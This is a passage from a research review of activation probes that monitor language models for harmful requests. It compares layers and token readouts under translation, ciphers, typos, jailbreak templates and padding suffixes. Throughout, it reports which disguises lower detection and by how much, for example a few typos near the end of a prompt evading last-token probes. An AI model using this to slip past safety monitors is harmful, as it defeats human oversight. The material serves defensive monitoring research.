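The most pessimistic results come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts that native speakers had corrected. At layer 16 of three models, they subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of harmful prompts, once in English (r_en) and once in the other language (r_x). They then calculated how much of the English difference remained:

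retained = 100 × (r_en · r_x) / (r_en · r_en)

The gap between harmful and safe prompts along the English direction was less than 10% of the gap in English for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, at 27%. Amharic in Llama was at −7.4%, so harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average.

That is hard to reconcile with the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues found in Amharic. The two studies used different layers and directions, but the safe prompts more likely explain the discrepancy. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from a different collection for each language or pair of languages, so r_x includes differences in topic and style as well as harm. Aziz and colleagues translated the same prompts into every language, which makes their comparison cleaner.

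Oppong and colleagues also trained probes on English at layers 14 to 24 and measured their confidence that harmful prompts in the other languages were unsafe. Confidence varied greatly with the layer. It was often low for Hausa and Twi, with isolated rises in later layers, and it increased with depth for Swahili in Llama. These rises are weak support for using late layers, because a probe's confidence can rise for all Swahili prompts, including safe ones. In Mistral, confidence was fairly high for harmful Swahili prompts, even though these prompts scored lower than safe Swahili prompts along the English direction at layer 16.

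### The model has to decode encoded text first

A model learns how French and English words correspond from its training data, but it may never have learned a particular cipher. A probe trained on plain text detects patterns that appear when the model represents a request's meaning, so it can work on an encoded request only after the model has decoded the text. Changing the layer won't help if the model can't decode it. If decoding takes the first half of the layers, for example, a probe in the first third will be too early to detect the request's meaning.

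The best test of this is in *Segment-Level Coherence*. He, Sel and colleagues used plain text to train probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect requests about biological weapons. They then encoded the users' messages with five schemes that replaced characters, reordered them or turned them into numbers. Across four types of probe, AUROC on the encoded messages was between 0.570 and 0.672, not far above chance (0.5).

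Next, they fine-tuned a version of the model on each scheme, using encoded conversations from a public chatbot dataset and worked examples of the rule. With the probes unchanged, AUROC rose to between 0.965 and 0.989. The paper's headline figure is 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. Fine-tuning had taught the model to read the scheme, and the model evidently represented the meaning in a form the old probes could use.

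The experiment can't identify a best layer, because each probe used the joined activations from all layers. Before fine-tuning, the probes failed even with access to every layer, which suggests that the choice of layer didn't cause the failure, although a single-layer probe might have done slightly better without noise from the other layers. The fine-tuned models also weren't trained to evade the probes, but an attacker with access to fine-tuning might add that training.

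A model may be able to decode some messages only by writing them out step by step. A monitor that checks only the prompt's activations could then miss a harmful request at every layer, even if the activations for the written-out text reveal it.

Other evidence also suggests that encodings are harder than languages. Verma and colleagues found that U was much lower for 20 artificial encodings than for natural languages, and the classifier's accuracy was 73.06%, even though its training data included some of the encodings. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes a pilot with eight politically sensitive prompts in Qwen3-8B. In cipher, the prompts scored about the same as harmless controls up to roughly the middle of the model, so using a middle layer did not solve the problem for this probe, though eight prompts are too few for firm conclusions.

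### Length and memory can look like decoding

A probe's above-chance score on encoded text doesn't prove that the model has decoded the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested this in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two language models built to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained linear probes on 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, all in plain text. They then applied the probes to 19 encoded versions, trying every layer and two token positions.

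In the strictest test by Zhang and colleagues, the probes detected harmful content under four encodings in each guard. All of these changed only the surface of the text, for example by inserting invisible characters or shuffling the words. An ordinary significance test had given 17 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other, but harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and the encodings preserved the difference. Allowing for length reduced the counts to six and seven. The strictest test also required each score to clearly beat the probe's scores on encodings that the guard's underlying model could not decode at all. For true ciphers, Zhang and colleagues report that they could not measure decoding, which leaves open whether any took place.

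Choosing the best of many layers also favours scores that are high by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the encoded prompts, finding the best score across all layers and positions after each shuffle, and comparing the real best score with those. Without such a correction, a study's best-layer score on encoded text may be inflated by chance.

Zhang and colleagues found another source of error. The encoded prompts were versions of the probe's training prompts, so it could recognise a particular prompt without detecting harm. With invisible characters inserted, some harmful prompts got past a guard even though the probe appeared to detect their content. This happened with 17 of the 100 harmful prompts in one guard and 23 in the other. When the tests used only prompts that the probes had not trained on in any form, the numbers fell to 8 and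 7 per 100.

Balani and Panda have the same problem, because they trained on all 450 English prompts in each test and then scored translations of those prompts. Their French and Spanish scores may therefore be higher than they would be on new requests. This also makes the Amharic result look even worse, since the probe scored close to chance despite having been trained on the English original of every prompt. Aziz and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing, so recognising individual prompts can't explain the transfer they found.

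## Does the token a probe reads matter more than its layer?

For typing errors, the token a probe reads probably matters more than its layer. A few typos near the end of a message can lower a last-token probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points, and reading other tokens at the same layer reduces the loss to less than one point. The typos also disturb activations by similar amounts at every depth tested. But no published experiment seems to have tried the same typos on probes at several layers, so there is much less evidence about the effect of layer. On prompts from new sources, changing the readout and moving to a slightly earlier layer helped by similar amounts.

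### What one typo does to the activations

David and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts, replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys, and measured how far the activation at each mistyped token rotated. They used typos that left the word's token count unchanged. The average rotation was between 43° and 56° in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the activation's length hardly changed. For comparison, the activations at the ends of two unrelated prompts were 34.6° apart on average in Llama's last layer.

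David and colleagues found no systematic trend in the rotation across the four layers they tested in each model. If deeper layers simply filtered out spelling noise, the rotation should shrink with depth. The layers tested in Llama and Qwen were at 28%, 53%, 78% and 100% depth. In Gemma they were all in the last third, so the Gemma result doesn't cover early or middle layers.

Some correction may happen before the first of those layers. *TokDrift* (2025) compared activations before and after changes to the spacing and naming style of computer code. The similarity between the two was almost zero at the input layer, then rose and levelled off. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the intended word was easiest to recover from the last token of a misspelled word at around layer 15. The word can be recovered even if the activation doesn't return to where it would have been without the typo, so this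 result is compatible with a large rotation at the same depth.

Models also don't seem to share one depth at which they fix typos. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond more strongly to typos than to clean text. Every model had many between 20% and 80% depth, but Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many near the end. Switching off the most responsive 0.5% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B lowered its accuracy on a word-guessing task from 86% to 73% with typos, but also from 100% to 84% without them, so these neurons do more than fix typos. Models may be unable to recover badly damaged words at any depth. *Word Form Matters* (2025) scrambled the letters within words and found that the gap in recovery between lightly and heavily scrambled words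 widened in deeper layers.

Distance from the typo affected the rotation much more clearly than layer depth did. Ten tokens after the typo, the rotation in Llama had fallen below 15% of its original size at all four layers. Qwen and Gemma showed a similar decline at their last layers, although Qwen's curves had bumps at 53% and 78% depth.

A smaller rotation limits how far a probe's score can move. If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ without changing length, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by at most:

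|w| × 2R sin(θ/2)

With |w| = 1 and R = 10, a 50° rotation can change the score by up to 8.5, but a 5° rotation by only up to 0.9.

Many probes read the end of the message, so errors there are the most dangerous. In Llama's last layer, mistyping a letter as one from a neighbouring key ten tokens before the end of the message rotated the end-of-message activation by 4.7°. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash by 26.4°.

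### A few typos against five probes

David and colleagues lowered detection from 97.4% to 85.4% by combining up to five small changes concentrated near the end of the message, such as a typo in the last word, a stray capital and a full stop in place of a question mark. A more flexible classifier didn't help, as a small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points.

Probes that used more tokens did much better. The table gives the loss in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points, for probes at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B (100% depth).

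| Probe | Tokens used | A few errors near the end | Typos in about half the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, uniform average | Last 16 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP, uniform average | All | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum (MultiMax) | All | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The MLP probe runs each token through a small neural network and averages the results. A few damaged tokens barely affect that average, but the probe can't give damaged tokens less weight when half the words contain typos. An attention probe uses learned weights, so it can reduce their influence. MultiMax keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores, so it can also rely on undamaged parts of the text.

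The last-token probe's performance dropped less when half the words had typos than when a message had only three or four errors, probably because the test with more typos left punctuation unchanged. An attacker therefore wouldn't have to garble much of a request to hide it from such a probe.

The models usually still understood the garbled requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, found that they had read the clean and altered versions as asking for the same thing in 94.6% of pairs. For harmful requests with typos in half the words, the figure for Llama was 98%, so misreading can't explain the probes' misses there. Across both kinds of typo and all three models, the models also switched from refusing to complying on 15 of 294 harmful requests, mostly with the heavier typos.

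David and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which putting character errors in harmful keywords, the words that matter most, lowered probe accuracy from about 95% to 80% in four models.

### Training on typos or reading past them

One remedy is to train the probe on noisy text. David and colleagues added a random mix of up to four kinds of error near the end of each training prompt and retrained the last-token probe. It then caught 97.5% of harmful prompts without errors and 93.8% of harmful prompts with the full set of errors. However, the builder has to guess which errors users will make.

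The other remedy moves the readout away from the errors:

1. The model processes the user's message as usual and stores the results in its cache, so that later tokens can use them without repeating the computation.
2. The monitoring system adds a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens in a separate system message.
3. A probe trained at this position reads the suffix's last token.
4. The system removes the suffix from the cache, and the model replies as if the suffix had never been there.

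This probe caught 99.3% of clean harmful prompts and 98.7% of harmful prompts with typos. The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. Distance only partly explains why the suffix works, because with the same wording at the same distance, a suffix in a system message left about half as much rotation as one inside the user's message.

The results were weaker on datasets outside the training data. Across seven of them, typos reduced the share of harmful prompts caught by 3.5 points for the ordinary last-token probe and 4.5 points for the suffix probe. The suffix probe still caught more harmful prompts with typos, 42.7% against 35.4%, but only because it caught more without them. The drops were small partly because a probe that catches few harmful prompts can't catch many fewer. On the two datasets where the ordinary probe worked best, typos reduced its share by 8.1 and 11.2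 points. The suffix's near-complete protection may therefore apply only to requests similar to the training data.

### When the last token misses a jailbreak

A jailbreak can cause the same problem without any typos. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests in three models. When Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, the probes caught 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% in Mistral-7B and 63.6% in OLMo3-7B. Making the probes wider didn't reliably help.

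Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 35–55% of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score exceeded the threshold on at least one token of the request. In Llama, the peak score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

Taking the highest score over the whole prompt would catch these jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. This weakens the evidence that high scores inside the requests reflect harm. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may not measure harm at all.

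A different method used the whole sequence of activations. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. Such a model treats a sequence as moving between a few hidden states, each with its own typical activations. The score shows which of the two fits a prompt better:

score = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / number of tokens

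This method caught 97–98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6–15% of the XSTest prompts, while the last-token probes flagged 23–36% of the XSTest prompts. But the test didn't include harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the method might partly detect the templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

### Choosing how to combine the tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared ways of combining tokens for Gemini while keeping the layer fixed near the middle of the model. The next table shows how much the method affected detection of requests for help with cyberattacks. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

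| Probe | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 70.5% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 3.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 2.4% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Both linear probes learn their weights in the same way but then combine the token scores differently. Suppose 20 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.88, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 5. But a long harmless prompt gets the same maximum if just one token scores 5 by chance. Short windows are a compromise, because a window scores highly only if several neighbouring tokens do.

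These differences are large enough that the choice of tokens matters considerably. But Kramár and colleagues give no matching results for other layers, so their results don't show whether it matters more than the layer.

### Asking the model to classify the request

A suffix can also be a question about the text before it. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added questions such as whether a passage contained violence, then trained a probe on the last token of the prompt. In a version of GPT-4o, this improved detection most when there were few training examples. A layer at about 75% depth worked best both with and without the question, so reading a different token didn't noticeably change which layer was best.

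They also found that averaging the raw activations over all tokens, or taking each dimension's maximum across tokens, did worse than reading the last token. This fits Gemini's poor results with a plain average. It is also consistent with the good results from maximum pooling, because those probes score each token before taking the maximum.

David and Fomin compared suffixes in three models to test which part of the question helps, again with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The table shows by how many points each suffix changed the results of a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over nine datasets.

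| Suffix | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | −9.1 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | −8.4 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +19.6 |

The meaningless A/B labels improved the overall ranking almost as much as the real ones, which suggests that the request to classify produced the improvement. But at the strict threshold, the A/B suffix lowered the true positive rate (TPR), while the real labels raised it from 30.9% to 50.5%. The effects varied by model. In Gemma-4-12B, even the instruction to read carefully raised TPR by 17.3 points, and in Qwen3.5-9B each of the three suffixes raised it by 4 to 5 points.

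David and Fomin also added suffixes when they compared the last layer with a slightly earlier one. Their probes combine all tokens, so the suffix gives them new tokens to use. This allows a rough comparison between changing the tokens a probe reads and changing its layer. The next table, calculated from their results with the malicious/benign suffix, shows the average gain in AUROC, in points, over a last-layer probe without a suffix. Its first row repeats the layer comparison given earlier.

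| Change | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a layer at 85–88% depth | +2.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Add the suffix | +2.7 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Do both | +4.0 | +2.4 | +0.9 |

Neither using the earlier layer nor adding the suffix was clearly more useful. Their gains also overlapped, since the suffix shrank the earlier layer's lead to 1.3 points in Gemma, 0.5 in Llama and 0.4 in Qwen. A good readout may therefore make the choice of layer less important. But both layers are late and the tests included no typos, so a middle layer or another form of obfuscation could change the comparison.

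### Experiments that vary both layer and token

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, used probes to stop harmful replies while the model was still writing them. At regular intervals, they inserted the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and trained a probe on one of them. At every layer of several models, this probe was more accurate than one reading the last token the model had written. Its accuracy exceeded 99.5% and varied little across the middle layers, so the choice of token mattered more there than the exact layer.

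Inserting a plain line break helped less than inserting one of the special tokens. However, the harmful replies all came from one specially trained GPT model and the harmless ones from public datasets, so part of the high accuracy may come from recognising who wrote the text. The layer comparison also didn't test how well each probe handled disguised text.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested every layer at five positions in the prompt. It applied probes trained on a model's safety judgments to prompts in which the model had to act. The probes' performance varied with both layer and position. In Qwen and Gemma, it was sometimes much worse 90% of the way through the prompt than at the last token. But these prompts were not disguised versions of the same request either.

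The missing experiment would test every combination of several layers and several readouts on the same disguises. David and colleagues came close when they measured how typos rotated activations at four layers of Llama, with and without a suffix. But they trained probes only at the last layer, and the effect of a rotation on the detection rate depends on the probe's direction. A last-token probe at a middle layer of Llama might lose much less than 12 points to the same typos, or it might lose just as much.

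## At what depth is harmful intent still readable under jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes?

Under many jailbreaks, harmful intent stays readable from about the middle of the model to its last layer, even when the model complies. Probes on middle and late layers do about equally well, and probes on the first third of layers do worse. Jailbreaks often suppress the model's refusal but leave much of the harm signal in place, so a probe for harm can still work under an attack that defeats a probe for refusal. There is almost no evidence comparing layers under optimised suffixes.

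### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, it may both represent the request as harmful and prepare to decline it. Researchers had earlier traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in each model's activations. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers then often used it to measure harmfulness, which makes sense only if models refuse whatever they represent as harmful.

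Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption on plainly worded requests that models handled wrongly, either accepting harmful instructions or refusing harmless ones. They formed two reference clusters from the activations for correctly handled requests, one for harmful instructions the models refused and one for harmless instructions they accepted. They then checked which cluster the activations for the mishandled requests were closer to.

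How the activations clustered depended on the token where they were read. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful instructions were closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless ones were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that end the user's turn, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Removing the formatting tokens also made the models refuse much less often, which suggests that the refusal partly forms at those tokens.

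*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares several neighbouring tokens, averaging over the middle layers. Only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model. The average shows that the signal exists in the middle layers, but not which of those layers is best or whether late layers would do as well.

The groupings could also arise if the last prompt token represents harm and the model accepts some harmful requests because it misjudges their harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore added each direction to the activations and followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

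This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of the request unchanged. "No" is also a typical refusal word, so the direction might push the model towards "No" regardless of that judgement. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to a question about a bomb request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", even though the request was just as harmful.

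### Why a harm probe can outlast a refusal probe

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report nearly perpendicular directions for a model's judgement of safety and its decision to answer.

Suppose one probe reads the harmfulness direction u, another reads the refusal direction r, and both directions have length 1. A jailbreak moves the activation 10 units away from refusal. The two scores change by:

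refusal score: −10 (r·r) = −10

harm score: −10 (u·r) = −10 × 0.1 = −1

If both scores started at 6 and both thresholds are 3, the refusal score falls to −4 and its probe misses the request. The harm score falls only to 5, so its probe still flags the request. These numbers are invented, and the two directions measured in Llama 2 come from different tokens, but the example shows why a probe's training labels matter. A probe trained on whether the model refused would learn a direction closer to r than to u.

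Experiments that change the model support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. When researchers edited models' weights to remove the refusal direction, the AUROC of harm probes changed by at most 0.003. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harmfulness signal. But neither experiment disguised the prompt, and a jailbreak can affect the harmfulness and refusal directions at once.

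Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally moved activations towards acceptance, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for only some of the prompts. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction before the model writes anything, and that different classes of attack occupy separate regions of the plane formed by the two directions. A harm probe could therefore do well against one class and badly against another at the same layer.

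Detection results are also mixed. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They tested it on prompts that had successfully jailbroken the model through persuasion, templates or adversarial suffixes. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

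Harmfulness is also harder to probe for than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A linear probe trained mostly on requests about weapons may therefore miss some requests about fraud, even undisguised ones.

### The last instruction token can mislead

Harm appears easiest to read at the last token of the instruction, but a direction calculated there may track punctuation instead of harm. *HARC* and Latent Guard both rely on a harmfulness direction, which researchers usually calculate at that token. Harmful and harmless datasets may end their instructions with different punctuation, as AdvBench and Alpaca do. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the harm direction at the last token in layers 11 and 13, and the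 identity of that token explained the scores in 71 of 75 training runs.

The readout from this direction depended strongly on the request's final token, but it also contained a consistent signal about the request. After the study removed differences between last tokens, models trained with the same recipe still gave similar harm scores to the same prompts, with an average corrected correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes.

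Adversarial suffixes make the weakness more serious because the attacker controls the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues compared token positions using plain instructions, so their results don't show that this position is still the best under attack. Reading the last token of the whole prompt avoids the attacker's final token, but the refusal signal is also strongest there.

### Three depth profiles that seem to disagree

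Published graphs of what happens to harmful prompts across layers appear to contradict one another, mostly because they plot different measurements. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found a harm signal that grew until the end of the model. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, found that jailbreaks had their largest effect in low and middle layers. In a forum post about Llama-3.1-70B, Hoffend (2025) described a signal that peaked and then fell by half.

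| Study | What it measured | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Separation of harmful from harmless prompts | Rises from layer 8 to layer 32 |
| Gao and colleagues | Displacement of jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts | Starts in the lowest layers, largest in low and middle ones |
| Hoffend | Displacement between two versions of a prompt | Peaks at layer 66 of 80, then falls by 51% |

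Separation is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts are in activation space, and displacement is how far a change to a prompt moves its activation. Both differ from detection, which is whether a particular probe puts the prompt on the right side of its threshold.

#### A signal that rises to the last layer

Mohammad and Bayazıt studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer l, they calculated a harm direction v(l), using the same kind of whitened mean difference that worked well on Schwarz's matched pairs. They then measured how closely the last token's activation pointed along it:

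p(l) = cosine similarity of h(l) and v(l)

For 500 randomly sampled harmful and harmless prompts, the average p for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32. The average for harmless prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero.

A rising average doesn't necessarily make detection easier, because the scores may also become more spread out. The relevant quantity is closer to:

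separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / spread within each group

As a hypothetical example, an earlier layer with a gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.02 has a separation of 5, while a later layer with a gap of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2 has a separation of only 2. The curve would be higher at the later layer, but the probe there would be worse. The direction v(l) also changes from layer to layer, so the graph doesn't show the growth of one fixed feature.

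#### A shift that starts in the lowest layers

Gao and colleagues used 32,507 prompts to compare how Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer model, represents harmless prompts, harmful prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, and jailbreaks that succeeded. The jailbreaks came from seven methods, including several that add optimised suffixes. After the last-token activations were reduced to two dimensions, the jailbreaks were separate from the plain harmful prompts in the lowest layers and stayed separate through the model. At every layer, fewer than 40% of jailbreaks fell inside the region that plain harmful prompts occupied.

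A linear probe might still catch the other 60%, since a jailbreak can leave that region in a direction the probe ignores. Gao and colleagues also conclude that harmful and harmless prompts are not linearly separable in most layers, but they base this on a two-dimensional plot of activations that have thousands of dimensions.

Almost any large change to the text, such as adding a story, a template or a string of unusual tokens, should also shift early activations, whether or not it hides harmful intent. The groups also differed in the model's response as well as in wording, because the plain harmful prompts all failed and the jailbreaks all succeeded.

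Gao and colleagues found that the jailbreaks clustered in the deepest layers and partly overlapped the region of plain harmful prompts. If anything, this is a reason to try a probe there, since one trained on plain harmful prompts might recognise more of the jailbreaks. They didn't test this with a detector.

The study by Gao and colleagues is still useful for its scale. Earlier studies, which used around 100 prompts or fewer per type, disagreed about whether the key effect of jailbreaks occurs in low, middle or deep layers. With 100 prompts of each type, most jailbreaks at layer 0 appeared on the harmless side of a linear boundary. When Gao and colleagues increased the harmless and harmful groups to 5,000 prompts each, about half of the jailbreaks aligned with harmful prompts. Small samples may therefore explain some of the disagreement about depth.

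#### A peak that isn't early

Hoffend tested 300 sets of three prompts, 60 of them about jailbreaks. Each set had an original prompt, a changed version that was meant to be harmful, and a paraphrase of the original. At every layer, Hoffend calculated:

net distance = distance(original, changed version) − distance(original, paraphrase)

The net distance peaked at layers 75–77 of 80 for ordinary harmful prompts and then fell by 6–13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked earlier, at layer 66 (about 83% of the way through the model), and then fell by 51%.

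The drop in distance could mean that late layers represent the original and changed prompts as the same harmful request, which would be good for a monitor. In one example, the original asks how to break into a car, and the changed version puts the same question inside a jailbreak wrapper. Both requests are harmful, so the distance between them measures the effect of the wrapper, and a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model stops representing the harm before it answers.

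Hoffend acknowledges that the wrapper's structure might explain the pattern and suggests putting harmless questions inside the same wrappers as a control. Without that control, the drop is not evidence that harmful intent becomes harder to read in late layers.

### Detection scores by third

Mohammad and Bayazıt also come closer to a direct test. Their detector, HERALD, describes how p changes across layers with seven numbers, such as its final value and how steadily it rises, and passes them to a small neural network. They trained it on the WildGuardMix dataset and repeated the test using only the early, middle or late layers.

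The table gives average F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses harmful prompts or raises false alarms. The control used all the layers but replaced the harm directions with random ones.

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions (control) | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |

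The early third of the layers beat the control by only about 3 points, while the middle and late thirds beat it by 7 to 8. Neither of those two was consistently better. Late layers led by 0.7 points in Llama and 0.9 in OLMo2, while middle layers led by 0.9 in Mistral. This supports only the part of the middle-layer hypothesis about avoiding early layers.

These scores are for harmful prompts in general, not only jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, Mohammad and Bayazıt report an F1 of 96.3 on WildJailbreak with OLMo2 using the last layer alone, against 96.5 for the best single layer. If late layers lost information about harm while computing a compliant answer, the last layer should have scored noticeably lower. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also reports that a final-layer probe succeeded on malicious requests that had bypassed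 a model's safety training, though it gives no comparable result for a middle layer.

Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which each prompt's harm signal passed a threshold. Jailbreaks passed it much earlier on average than direct harmful requests, which makes the jailbreak scores harder to interpret. In Llama, the average was layer 7.4 for jailbreaks (23% depth) and 14.2 for direct requests (44%). In OLMo2, the averages were 5.9 and 13.1.

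They attribute the pattern to jailbreaks revealing their intent gradually, but that happens over many tokens, and these measurements follow a single token through the layers. A simpler explanation is that the early harm directions partly detect the unusual style of jailbreaks, much as the entropy signal described earlier tracked prompt structure.

### Recognised as harmful, then answered

The difference between representing harm and refusing also appears across layers. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. They trained a linear probe at each layer on the last token of the prompt. By layer 16 of 32 (50% depth), the probe's AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.946.

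In a further test on 200 harmful prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 62 that the probe at layer 20 (63% depth) had placed on the harmful side of its threshold (a positive "danger margin"). A monitor at that layer could have flagged all 62.

This 31% is not a detection rate, because the other 138 prompts include any that the model refused and any whose harmful answers the probe failed to anticipate. Li and Harris don't give the split, so the count of 62 is consistent with the probe catching nearly every jailbreak or missing many.

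Li and Harris appear to have run this test on FlexiDepth, a version of Llama that can skip layers 17 to 32. FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.7% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.3% for the full model. Some of the 62 failures may therefore have happened because the model skipped layers, rather than because the wording hid the prompt's harmful intent.

Li and Harris turned individual layers on and off to test what happens after harm becomes readable. In one case, the layer 16 probe gave a strong harmful score to a request for fake news about a disaster. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and complied when it skipped that layer. But skipping one later layer usually didn't change the outcome. In their stricter analysis, it turned six refusals into harmful answers and left another 170 unchanged.

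They also started from FlexiDepth's usual pattern of skipped layers and restored one layer at a time while the model processed the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 reduced the rate of harmful answers to a set of WildJailbreak prompts from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference.

Mohammad and Bayazıt found a similar region in ordinary models by removing the harm direction from one layer at a time. In Llama, removing it where the harm signal rose fastest, typically around layers 14–18, reduced refusals of jailbreak prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or 30 lowered them only to 88–89%.

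Both experiments suggest that layers at or slightly after the middle play a large part in turning a harm signal into a refusal. As with Aziz and colleagues' similar result, this doesn't make them the best layers for a monitor. Removing the signal at layer 30 may have little effect because the model has already used it, but a probe can still read it there.

### What changes when the attack is a suffix

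There is much less evidence on optimised suffixes. In Gao and colleagues' study, suffix attacks shifted activations from the lowest layers onwards, but the study measured that shift, not how well probes detect the attacks. Zhao and colleagues included prompts with suffixes in their tests of Latent Guard, but they used those tests to compare detectors, not layers. Neither study shows at which depth a probe catches the most suffix attacks.

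Mohammad and Bayazıt ran what they describe as a test of robustness to suffix attacks, but the suffixes they added to jailbreak prompts were 10 to 200 harmless tokens. They compared the standard detector with a version that used the highest value of p at any layer.

| Added tokens | Standard detector (F1) | Highest value at any layer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| 50 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
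| 100 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| 200 | 81.5 | 83.8 |

With 200 tokens of padding, the standard detector lost 4.8 points and the version that used the highest value lost 2.1. Both read the same last token, so the harm signal must have stayed fairly strong in at least some layers after the padding disrupted its overall pattern. The results don't identify those layers, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

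The padding test shows that text separating the request from the readout position can weaken detection even if nobody has optimised it, which fits the last-token misses that Doda found under jailbreak templates. An optimised suffix might weaken detection more, with far fewer tokens, because it is designed to change the model's response. The F1 losses of 2 to 5 points are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a real suffix attack.

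Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a harder test with 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it, including suffixes, role-play and fictional framing. HERALD's F1 fell from 95.8 to 93.1 in Llama and from 98.4 to 95.7 in OLMo2, while Llama Guard 3 scored 94.8 on the same prompts. HERALD coped well with unfamiliar attacks, but it combined every layer, so these scores don't show at what depth intent was readable. The paper also gives no separate score for suffixes.

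These attacks are all fixed and target the model rather than the probe. Adaptive attacks can defeat known probes, although some probe designs resist them better than others.

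## Are deception probes more robust at middle layers?

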